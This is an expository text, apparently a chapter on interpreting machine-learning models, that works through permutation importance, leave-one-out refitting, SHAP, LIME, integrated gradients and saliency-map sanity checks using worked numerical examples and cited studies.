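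Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2015 with an additive model, which they trained on 9,847 patients with 46 variables. The model had 56 terms, ten of them for pairs of variables, and it predicted slightly better than logistic regression and a random forest on 4,352 other patients. Its asthma term was again negative. The terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain were also negative, which nobody had noticed in the original project. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

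The curves also revealed problems with the data. The one for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, and no patient had a recorded value in that range. The dataset apparently used 0 for any heart rate that staff considered normal or did not measure, which covered 91% of the patients. A single importance score for heart rate would not have shown this.

An expert can repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Deleting the asthma column and retraining is less safe. Caruana and colleagues warn that this would change the remaining curves, because the variables are correlated. The terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease might then absorb part of the asthma effect, and it would be harder to recognise there.

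Nobody could tell from the training data alone that the term needed repair, because asthmatic patients in it did die less often. Someone had to know how hospitals treat them. Whether the term needs repair also depends on the model's purpose. In his 2022 slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana calls the unrepaired model a good one for a health insurer, which needs to predict what will happen to patients under the care they usually get. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know what would happen without that care.

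## Changing a trained model's inputs to see what matters

Caruana and colleagues found the asthma problem by reading one term of an additive model. Random forests and large neural networks have no separate term for asthma, but anyone who can run a model can change its inputs and see how its output changes. Several popular explanation methods work this way, and they can give very different scores to the same variable.

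Suppose again that the bank has two identical income columns, $X_1$ from the application form and $X_2$ from the tax office. Income is in standard deviations from the average, so each column has mean 0 and variance 1. The outcome $Y$ is the amount repaid, on the same scale, and it always equals income. The trained model averages the two columns, which makes every prediction correct:

$$f(x)=\tfrac12x_1+\tfrac12x_2$$

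### Shuffling a column

To compute permutation importance, the analyst measures the model's error on held-out data, shuffles one column, and runs the same model on the altered rows. The importance is the rise in error:

$$\text{PI}_j=\frac1n\sum_i L\big(y_i,f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-\frac1n\sum_i L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

Here $L$ is the error on one row, such as the squared error, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is row $i$ with a shuffled value of variable $j$. The result depends on the shuffle, so analysts usually average the results of several shuffles.

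Suppose half the borrowers have an income of 1 and the other half −1. After the analyst shuffles $X_1$, about half the borrowers still have the right value in that column, and the model still predicts correctly for them. The others have 1 in one column and −1 in the other, so the model predicts 0 and the squared error is 1. The average error rises from 0 to about 0.5. Shuffling $X_2$ instead has the same effect.

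*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that for a linear model fitted by least squares, permuting $x_j$ in the training data raises the squared error by an expected $2w_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j)$, which here is $2\times\frac14\times1=0.5$. Changing a variable's units doesn't change this score, because the weight shrinks as the variance grows. But squaring the weights makes differences between variables look larger. For example, standardized weights of 0.8 and −0.3 give importances of 1.28 and 0.18, a ratio of about 7 to 1.

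Shuffling can also detect interactions that filter scores miss. In the earlier example where a borrower repays exactly when the due dates match his pay pattern, the due dates alone don't predict repayment. But if we shuffled the due dates, a perfect model would get half its predictions wrong, so the due dates have an importance of 0.5.

Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, derive a formula that shows why the two opposite effects don't cancel. Suppose the model gives the true average outcome for every combination of inputs, and the variable has several categories with shares $p_a$. Then

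$$\text{PI}=\sum_a\sum_{b\ne a}p_a\,p_b\;E\big[(m_a-m_b)^2\big]$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are a borrower's average outcomes under categories $a$ and $b$ with the other variables unchanged, and $E$ averages over the borrowers in category $a$. Switching the schedule helps some borrowers and harms others, but the squared difference is 1 for all of them, so the sum is $2\times\frac12\times\frac12\times1=0.5$.

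Khan and colleagues interpret these differences as causal effects under two conditions: no unrecorded factor influences both the variable and the outcome, and every category of the variable occurs at every combination of the other variables. Credit enquiries fail the first condition because unrecorded job trouble leads to both enquiries and defaults. The income columns fail the second because no borrower has a high value in one and a low value in the other.

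### Leaving a variable out and refitting

Leave-one-covariate-out importance (LOCO) compares the original model with a new one, $f^{-j}$, which the software trains without variable $j$:

$$\text{LOCO}_j=\frac1n\sum_i L\big(y_i,f^{-j}(x_i)\big)-\frac1n\sum_i L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)$$

Without $X_1$, the software learns $f(x)=x_2$, which is still perfect, so $X_1$ has an importance of 0. $X_2$ also has an importance of 0, for the same reason. The bank can stop collecting either column without losing accuracy, but if it drops both, its best prediction is the average and the squared error rises to 1. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing or shuffling pairs of variables together and refitting, because scores for one variable at a time don't measure this joint importance.

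Even without duplicates, LOCO gives smaller numbers than shuffling. Khan and colleagues show that permutation importance is exactly twice LOCO if the true relationship is a sum of separate terms and the variable is independent of the others. When a column is missing, the best model replaces that column's term with its average, which adds the term's variance to the squared error. Shuffling replaces the term with another borrower's, and the squared difference between two random borrowers' terms averages twice the variance.

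The gap widens as variables overlap. For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch show that LOCO is approximately

$$w_j^2\operatorname{Var}(x_j)\,(1-R_j^2)$$

where $R_j^2$ is again the share of the variation in $x_j$ that the other variables can predict. If two variables have a correlation of 0.9 with each other, $1-R_j^2$ is 0.19, so permutation importance is more than ten times LOCO.

Refitting takes a lot of computation, since thirty variables require thirty new models. It also introduces noise, because a new forest or neural network differs from the old one partly by chance. Shuffling a variable's column before retraining, instead of removing it, keeps the number of columns the same. Hooker and Mentch find that this makes the original and retrained models easier to compare statistically.

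### Dividing up a prediction with Shapley values

Permutation importance and LOCO measure a variable's importance over a whole dataset, while a Shapley value describes the variable's contribution to a single prediction. Lloyd Shapley proposed the formula in 1953 as a way to divide a payoff among cooperating players. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating these values for models.

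The calculation needs a value $v(S)$ for every set of variables $S$. In the version that Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the variables in $S$ have the applicant's values and the others come from rows of background data:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]$$

For an applicant with an income of 2, the average prediction is 0 if neither column is fixed, 1 if one is fixed at 2, and 2 if both are. Fixing $X_1$ raises the average by 1 whether it is fixed first or second, so its Shapley value is 1. The same is true of $X_2$. The two values add up to 2, the difference between the applicant's prediction and the average.

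With $p$ variables, the Shapley value averages a variable's contribution over every order:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\not\ni j}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the variables in $S$ come before $j$. Thirty variables have more than a billion possible sets, so software usually uses only a sample of them. For trees, software can compute exact values much faster by using the splits.

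| Calculation | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one column | 0.5 | 0.5 | How much the error of this model rises |
| Leave one column out and refit | 0 | 0 | How much accuracy the bank loses without the column |
| Shapley value for an income of 2 | 1 | 1 | How far the column moves this prediction from the average |

A bank that wants to save money by collecting less data should look at the zeros, while an engineer who wants to know what would happen if the form-income column became corrupted should look at the 0.5.

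### Rows that could not exist

If the bank shuffles the age column, it may create a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. No training row resembles this person, so the model has to extrapolate, and its prediction may have little relevance to real borrowers.

Hooker and Mentch tested how correlation between variables affects permutation importance, using ten variables that each ranged from 0 to 1. The outcome was a weighted sum of the variables plus a little noise. The first five variables had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the variables were independent and the data had 2,000 rows, permutation importance ranked them by weight in a linear model, a random forest and a neural network. But when $X_1$ and $X_2$ had a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the neural network ranked both above the other variables with a weight of 1, and often above the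 variable with a weight of 1.2. The linear model still ranked the variables correctly.

They then used a simpler case to see what goes wrong in a forest. The outcome is $X_1$ plus noise, and $X_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with $X_1$. Nearly all the training rows have two low values or two high ones. Shuffling creates rows with a low $X_1$ and a high $X_2$, a corner with almost no training data. No final group in any tree covers only that corner, so some trees predict the average of nearby rows where both values are low, and others use rows where both are high. The forest's prediction therefore depends on $X_2$, and shuffling $X_2$ raises the error. Neural networks trained on such data gave different predictions from one another in the empty corners, which also inflated the scores.

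The same problem affects plots that show how a prediction changes as one variable changes and the others stay fixed. Hooker and Mentch found that these curves followed the true relationship fairly well where there was data but could depart from it elsewhere.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found much larger errors with the Boston housing dataset, which has 506 neighbourhoods, 13 variables, and house prices in thousands of dollars. Their linear regression with interaction terms predicted well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.92 on test data. Shuffling the variable for land zoned for large plots gave it the highest importance, about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the model did far worse on the shuffled rows than a model that always predicts the average price. When they restricted the shuffling to keep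 the rows more realistic, the importance fell to 0.72.

SHAP had a similar problem with this model. For one neighbourhood with a predicted price of 6.0, the property-tax variable got a value of 448. Shapley values must add up to the prediction minus the average, here 6.0 minus about 22.5, or about −16.5, so the other variables' values had to total about −464. The calculation had included a predicted price of −1,000, or minus a million dollars. The random forest trained on the same data was much less affected, probably because a forest averages training outcomes and so cannot predict a price outside their range.

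### Restricting the shuffles

Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, point out that shuffling a column breaks its links with both the outcome and the other variables, so a high score can come from breaking either link. They propose shuffling only within groups of similar rows, for example among people of about the same age. Their software forms the groups separately for each tree, using that tree's thresholds on the variables correlated with the shuffled one.

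Strobl and colleagues tested shuffling within groups on twelve variables. The first four had correlations of 0.9 with each other, and the rest were independent. $X_1$ and $X_2$ had weights of 5, and the independent $X_5$ and $X_6$ had weights of −5. Ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated variables. Shuffling within groups gave $X_1$, $X_2$, $X_5$ and $X_6$ about the same importance, which Strobl and colleagues count as a success because the weights are the same size. Correlated variables with weights of 2 and 0 still scored higher than independent variables with weights of the same size, but by less than with ordinary shuffling.

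A fully conditional method should give $X_1$ about 13% of the importance of $X_5$, because the other three correlated variables predict 87% of the variation in $X_1$ and only the remaining 13% should be shuffled. The scores were equal instead, probably because the groups were too coarse to remove most of the correlation. The method's scores therefore fall somewhere between marginal and conditional importance.

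The method that Borgonovo and colleagues used on the housing data makes finer adjustments. It first converts every column to a bell-shaped distribution, keeping the order of the values. It then predicts one column from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions, and converts the result to the original scale. If the converted columns jointly follow a normal distribution, the new rows have the same distribution as the real ones. A variant generates the new values as knockoffs instead and has a similar guarantee.

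The two methods can still disagree. On the housing data, the variant gave the zoning variable an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 from the shuffled errors. Borgonovo and colleagues also tried two scores that move a variable only a short distance from its real value. In the ten-variable test, one gave values and rankings far from the true ones, and the other treated $X_1$ and $X_2$ as if they were uncorrelated.

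Even a perfect restricted shuffle changes what the score measures. Borgonovo and colleagues computed the importance of variables in the ten-variable test from the true formula. The importance of $X_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with $X_2$ rises from 0 to 0.9, because most of what $X_1$ could contribute is also available from $X_2$. $X_1$ then scores lower than a variable with half its weight, which scores 0.044. A perfect restricted shuffle would leave each of the bank's two identical columns unchanged, so both would score zero, as with LOCO.

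Whether ordinary shuffling is biased depends on the question. In *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010) repeated the twelve-variable simulation and found that the correlated variable with a weight of 0 had a correlation of 0.79 with the outcome, while those with weights of −5 had only −0.36. A geneticist looking for the region of the genome that affects a disease may want a high score for a marker that merely lies close to the responsible gene, but a bank that wants to know whether a column adds anything does not want a high score for a column that is merely correlated with a useful one. When Nicodemus and colleagues set all the weights to zero, ordinary permutation importance was only negligibly higher for the correlated variables, so correlation between predictors creates little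 importance by itself.

Retraining the model after shuffling a variable, rather than only shuffling it, can change which variables an analyst keeps. Hooker and Mentch predicted hourly bike rentals from 14 variables. Temperature ranked high when they shuffled it in the trained forest but low when they shuffled it and retrained. They warn that an analyst relying on scores from shuffling alone might keep temperature and drop the year. In the title of a 2021 version of the paper, they and Siyu Zhou write that variable importance "requires at least one more model". That model either replaces the original or generates realistic values.

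### The choices behind a Shapley value

A Shapley value depends on which rows the analyst uses as background data. For a scorecard, it is the applicant's points for an answer minus the average points in the background data. The refused applicant's Shapley values are therefore the negatives of her shortfalls in the CFPB's two comparisons. The value for her income is −15 if the background is all applicants but −4 if it is those who just passed, so the choice of background can change her list of reasons.

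The analyst must also decide how to fill in the variables that are not yet fixed. The marginal version takes them from background rows regardless of the applicant's other values, which can create impossible people. The conditional version uses only values that are plausible given those already fixed:

$$v(S)=E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

For the model that averages the two income columns, both versions give 1 and 1. If the bank's formula is instead $f(x)=x_1$, the marginal version gives 2 to $X_1$ and 0 to $X_2$. The conditional version still gives 1 to each, because anyone who knows that $X_2$ is 2 also knows that $X_1$ is 2. So it gives half the credit to a column the model never uses. A lender that reported this column as a reason for refusal would probably violate the US rule that reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored.

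In 2020, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that neither version solves the problem, because marginal values depend on unrealistic inputs and conditional values change when someone adds a redundant variable, even if the model ignores it. For example, a third copy of income would reduce the share of $X_1$ from 1 to 2/3 without changing any prediction. They concluded that fixing these problems requires further assumptions, such as a causal model of how the variables affect each other. They also argued that Shapley values don't give people the information they usually want from an explanation, such as what they could change to get a different result.

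Defenders of the marginal version, including Dominik Janzing and colleagues, reply that a model's inputs are not the same as the things they describe. Typing a new number into one field doesn't change the other fields, so an explanation of the model should vary the fields separately. Hugh Chen and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, argue that marginal values suit someone who wants to know what the model does, while conditional values suit someone who wants to learn about the data. Their argument answers the objection about unused variables, but not the one about unrealistic inputs. Such inputs are harmless for a scorecard, because every term is known, but they were not harmless for the Boston regression.

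Joao Marques-Silva and Xuanxiang Huang have a different objection, which applies even when all the variables are independent. They call a variable irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of values that guarantees the prediction. They constructed models in which irrelevant variables get larger Shapley values than relevant ones. A small lending model can show how this happens:

| | Steady job | No steady job |
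|---|---|---|
| Existing customer | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| New customer | 4,000 | 0 |

The numbers are credit limits, and all four groups are equally common, so the average limit is 2,500. An existing customer with a steady job has a limit of 3,000, which her customer status alone guarantees. But the Shapley value of that status is zero, because it raises the average limit by 500 (from 2,500 to 3,000) if it is considered first and lowers it by 500 (from 3,500 to 3,000) if it is considered after her job. Her job raises the average by 1,000 if it is considered first and by nothing if it is considered second, so its Shapley value is 500.

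One reply is that these values correctly answer a different question. They divide up the 500 by which her limit exceeds the average, and her customer status contributes opposite amounts in the two orders. But a customer who read the values as reasons would wrongly conclude that her limit depended on her job. Marques-Silva and Huang later proposed keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value assigned to each set of variables. If $v(S)$ is 1 when the variables in $S$ guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, her customer status gets 1 and her job gets 0. This fixes the example, but the values no longer add up to a difference in credit limits.

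### LIME's local approximation

LIME stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced it in 2016. It explains one prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the complicated model's output near one input $x$:

1. The software generates several thousand altered inputs $z_k$ and runs the model on each.
2. It gives each a weight $\pi(z_k)$ that falls with its distance from $x$.
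3. It chooses the weights of the linear model by minimizing

$$\sum_k\pi(z_k)\Big(f(z_k)-w_0-\sum_jw_jz_{kj}\Big)^2+\Omega(w),\qquad \pi(z)=e^{-d(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two inputs, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weights fall, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that keeps the number of variables small. The explanation is the list of weights $w_j$.

The result can depend heavily on $\sigma$. Suppose a model approves everyone who earns at least 29,500 and refuses everyone else, and the bank wants to explain why it refused someone who earns 25,500. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the explanation counts all incomes within a fixed distance of hers equally and ignores the rest. Within 3,000 of her income, the model refuses everyone, so the weight on income is zero. Within 8,000, the best-fitting straight line rises by 7 percentage points per extra 1,000 of income. Within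 16,000, it rises by 4.4. She needs exactly 4,000 more to be approved, but none of these weights gives that amount.

Hooker and Mentch point out that methods that examine a model only near real data will miss a threshold far from every observed row, even if the predictions on either side are very different. They add that these methods avoid extrapolation. But LIME's standard software for tables draws each column separately, so it can also produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. People who want to hide what a model does can also make such explanations misleading.

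### How SHAP can inherit a forest's bias

SHAP examines the finished forest, but it still shares impurity importance's bias towards variables with many possible thresholds. Loecher (2020) showed this in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* by training a random forest to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic, with the passengers' ID numbers included as a variable. SHAP gave the ID number a clearly non-zero importance, while permutation importance on out-of-bag rows did not.

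He also repeated the earlier simulations with one continuous variable and four categorical ones. When none of the five was related to the outcome, SHAP still gave higher importance to the continuous variable and to the categorical variables with many categories. Li and colleagues found that the bias grows with the depth of the trees.

The forest's trees split on the passenger IDs, and changing an ID could change a prediction, so the credit SHAP gives the IDs is accurate about the model. Loecher describes this credit as a violation of one of SHAP's defining properties, that a missing variable should get no credit, but the forest did use the IDs. The only mistake would be to conclude that ID numbers had something to do with survival.

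Computing SHAP only on out-of-bag rows doesn't solve the problem, because the global score averages the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. In the bank's earlier tree, for example, the random file number contributed $+5/6$ to one applicant's prediction and $-1/6$ to five others. These contributions come from a simpler method than SHAP, but the arithmetic is similar. Their average size is

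$$\tfrac16\times\tfrac56+\tfrac56\times\tfrac16=0.28$$

If one in six new applicants also has a file number above the threshold, the average is 0.28 for them too. To address this, Loecher multiplies each contribution by the outcome before averaging, as Li and colleagues do to correct impurity importance. This removed the passenger ID's importance on the out-of-bag data.

In *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests* (2023), Loecher returned to the problem. One of his corrections shrinks the SHAP values from training rows if they disagree with values from other rows. Another uses a smoothed version of the out-of-bag values. Zhu and colleagues compared both with a method of their own, in the 50-variable simulation designed by Li and colleagues, which Loecher had also used in 2020. The table again gives the probability that a relevant variable scores higher than an irrelevant one:

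| Score | Loecher (1,000 rows) | Zhu and colleagues (2,000 rows) |
|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 0.10 | not tested |
| Permutation importance | 0.65 | not tested |
| Ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| SHAP on training rows only | 0.56 | not tested |
| SHAP on out-of-bag rows | 0.73 | 0.85 (smoothed) |
| Shrunken SHAP | not tested | 0.79 |
| Cautious end of SHAP interval | not tested | 0.83 |
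| Best corrected impurity score | 0.92 | not tested |

Zhu and colleagues averaged only five repetitions, so the difference between 0.82 and 0.83 may well be chance. Ordinary SHAP did much better in their simulation than in Loecher's. One likely reason is tree size, since Loecher let final groups shrink to a single row, while the forests in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments had at least five rows per group.

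Their method gives each SHAP value as an interval, which shows how much the value could change if a few extra training rows with unknown outcomes were added to the final groups of a tree without changing the splits. Suppose four of the five borrowers in a group defaulted, a rate of 0.80. With two extra borrowers, the rate could be anywhere from $4/7=0.57$ to $6/7=0.86$. In a group of 500 borrowers with the same default rate, two extra borrowers would keep the rate between 0.797 and 0.801. SHAP values are weighted sums of these rates, so the software can compute the intervals without retraining. The global score uses the value in each interval closest to zero, so it falls most for variables whose importance comes from small groups.

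The intervals also show when a ranking is too close to trust. For one patient whom a decision tree classified as non-diabetic, blood glucose had the largest SHAP value, 0.137, followed by body mass index (BMI) with 0.130. With two extra rows, the intervals were 0.133 to 0.141 for glucose and 0.122 to 0.135 for BMI. These intervals overlap, so either feature could be the most important, but both clearly rank above age, whose interval ended at 0.073.

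Zhu and colleagues checked the interval widths by retraining models on 100 resamples of the data. For forests, variables with wider intervals usually had SHAP values that varied more between resamples, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.92 on four datasets. For single trees, the correlations were only 0.36 to 0.57. Retraining a single tree can change its splits completely, but the intervals are calculated as if the splits were fixed.

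## Gradients and attention weights in neural networks

Shuffling inputs one at a time is practical for a model with thirty variables but not for one that takes images, since even a small photograph has tens of thousands of pixels. Neural networks allow a faster method, because the software that trains them already computes slopes, called gradients, and can compute the slope of an output with respect to every input in a single backward pass. Many networks that process text also compute attention weights, which people often treat as a ranking of the words that mattered.

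### The slope at one input

The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is the rate at which the output changes when $x_j$ changes by a tiny amount and the other inputs stay the same. In a linear model it is the weight, so in the bank's two-term formula the gradient for income is 0.4 for every applicant. In a neural network it differs from one example to another. Analysts often display an image classifier's gradients as a picture called a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most.

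A gradient can be zero even where an input matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a tiny example that uses the ReLU, a common building block of neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$f(x)=1-\text{ReLU}(1-x),\qquad \text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

| $x$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
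| Gradient | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output rises until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays flat, which is called saturation. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the output would fall from 1 to 0 if $x$ fell to 0. The gradient correctly measures the effect of small changes in $x$, but a zero gradient doesn't mean that the input didn't matter. Multiplying the gradient by the input, another common score, also gives zero, because $2\times0=0$.

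### Adding up the slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, compares the input $x$ with a baseline $x'$ that represents missing information, such as a black image. The software moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance:

$$\text{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

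With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the saturated unit has a gradient of 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, so the score is $2\times0.5=1$, which equals the difference between $f(2)=1$ and $f(0)=0$. The scores of all the inputs add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the software approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

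The score depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, the output is flat along the whole path, so the input gets a score of zero. A black baseline also gives every black pixel a score of zero, because $x_j-x'_j=0$, even if the network recognises a beetle by its black colour.

Completeness doesn't determine how to divide the total, either. Suppose a credit limit is the smaller of two amounts, $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an applicant at $(1,3)$. Integrated gradients attributes the whole limit to $x_1$, which is the smaller amount at every point on the path after the baseline. Shapley values attribute half to each variable, because neither raises the limit without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

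They favor the straight path, arguing that only it treats interchangeable variables equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to claims that the method is unique, and they prove corrected versions of those claims under additional conditions. Newer variants use curved paths. According to *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), these keep completeness and the other original properties, except possibly the equal treatment of interchangeable variables.

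### Randomising the weights and the labels

Saliency maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether the maps would look just as convincing for a network that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained image classifier, with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, starting at the output and going back through 17 blocks. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals. They ran the same test on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothes.

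Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight coarse regions of the image. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

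Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signs of the scores became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the randomising began, but the outline of the bird in one photograph remained visible after several blocks. A linear model with four pixels shows how this can happen. With a black baseline, each score is the pixel's value times its weight:

| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
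| Trained weight | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Random weight | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0.9 |

Both models' maps highlight the two bright pixels because the outline comes from the image itself. Someone who ignores the signs could mistake the second map for a sensible explanation.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each handwritten digit, and integrated gradients maps still clearly showed the digits.

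The result of such a test also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object for trained networks and produced different maps for random ones. In a photograph with a single object, an edge detector and a good explanation may highlight many of the same pixels, which makes the test harder to interpret.

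Recent studies still find methods that fail randomisation tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image classifier and found that SplitLRP's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, randomising the final classifier alone lowered the correlation to 0.39 for Grad-CAM but only to 0.75 for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image. Randomising the whole network lowered the correlations to 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Integrated gradients did well on a weather-forecasting network in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which compared the method's maps with those from five randomised copies of the network, so its mixed result on photographs doesn't carry over to every kind of data.

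*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing these tests necessary but not sufficient. For example, a method that used the network's weights to seed a random-number generator would pass both and explain nothing. But *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends that interpretability methods in general be compared against a randomised network, to catch findings that would appear in any network of the same design.

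### Removing pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is to delete the pixels that a method ranks highest and see whether accuracy falls. But a photograph with most of its pixels greyed out looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network may fail for that reason alone, as with the impossible rows. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018; a different Hooker) avoided this problem in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by retraining. They replaced the top-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, trained five networks from scratch on the altered images, and measured their accuracy.

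Removing 90% of pixels at random from the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cut the original network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but retrained networks reached 63.5%. The remaining 10% of pixels therefore still contained most of the useful information.

The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy on ImageNet with 90% of pixels removed. A good ranking should produce a *low* figure.

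| How the pixels were ranked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| At random | 63.5% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 10.4% |

All three basic methods did worse than random. One reason is that Hooker and colleagues ranked the signed scores, so pixels with strongly negative scores came last and stayed in the image. When they squared the scores first, the basic methods did slightly better than random. VarGrad and averaging the squared gradients of noisy copies did far better. Both tended to remove whole objects, while the basic methods removed pixels scattered across the image.

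The retrained networks are new models that can use information the original network didn't use, so these figures don't prove that the basic methods misdescribe the original. As with leave-one-covariate-out importance, a retrained model can also use one redundant input in place of another, and Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy is gone.

The benchmark also favours some maps for their texture. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), integrated gradients again did badly on small photographs: accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. But smoothing another method's maps raised its performance to about that of the best methods tested. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, updated for a 2026 workshop) finds a persistent bias towards blurry maps. Neighbouring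 pixels are usually similar, so a blurry map removes a pixel together with the neighbours that could replace it, while a scattered map leaves some of those neighbours in place. VarGrad's lead may therefore overstate how much better it identifies what the network uses.

### What complete attributions cannot reveal

Completeness sounds like a guarantee of a good explanation, but two models can have the same complete scores and behave in opposite ways. Suppose the bank has two models that use only income $x$, in tens of thousands:

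$$f_A(x)=\tfrac12x,\qquad f_B(x)=\begin{cases}2x & \text{if } x\le1\\ 3-x & \text{if } x>1\end{cases}$$

Both models give an applicant who earns 20,000 a score of 1, and both give 0 at a baseline of zero. Any complete method must therefore assign her income an importance of 1 in both models. But a raise would increase her score under $f_A$ and reduce it under $f_B$.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem is general. Their theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-variable terms, each variable gets the score it would get from its own term alone. The theorem requires that the model class include simple piecewise-linear functions like those above, as neural networks do, and that the baseline include values outside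 the range of changes the user is asking about.

Now take any two ways in which a model might respond to a variable near an applicant's value, such as rising and falling. The theorem says that for any rule that uses only the scores to tell them apart,

$$\text{specificity}\le1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Here sensitivity is the rule's guaranteed rate of detecting a falling response, and specificity is its guaranteed rate of recognising a rising one. A rule that guarantees 80% for one can guarantee at most 20% for the other. A rule that ignores the model and answers "falling" 80% of the time does equally well.

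These are worst-case guarantees, and the methods might work better on the networks that people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tables and three image collections. They used each method to judge whether raising a variable would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the variable at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in nearly every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

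Part of the failure on the first question comes from how Bilodeau and colleagues read the scores. They take a high score as a sign that raising the variable helps. But on the bank's scorecard, the refused applicant's income has a Shapley value of −15 because it is low, and a higher income would help her. With an average applicant as the baseline, their rule would be close to guessing even for a linear model. For a linear model, dividing each score by the variable's difference from the baseline would fix this. Bilodeau and colleagues found that integrated gradients generally worked better with each variable's minimum as the baseline, where this difference is never negative. This problem with the experiment does not affect the theorem.

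The theorem does not apply to several questions. If the model is linear, the scores determine its behaviour. For a sufficiently small change to the input, the gradient gives the correct answer, since it is not a complete method and doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Integrated gradients and SHAP can also still be used for what they are defined to do, which is to divide the difference between a prediction and its baseline.

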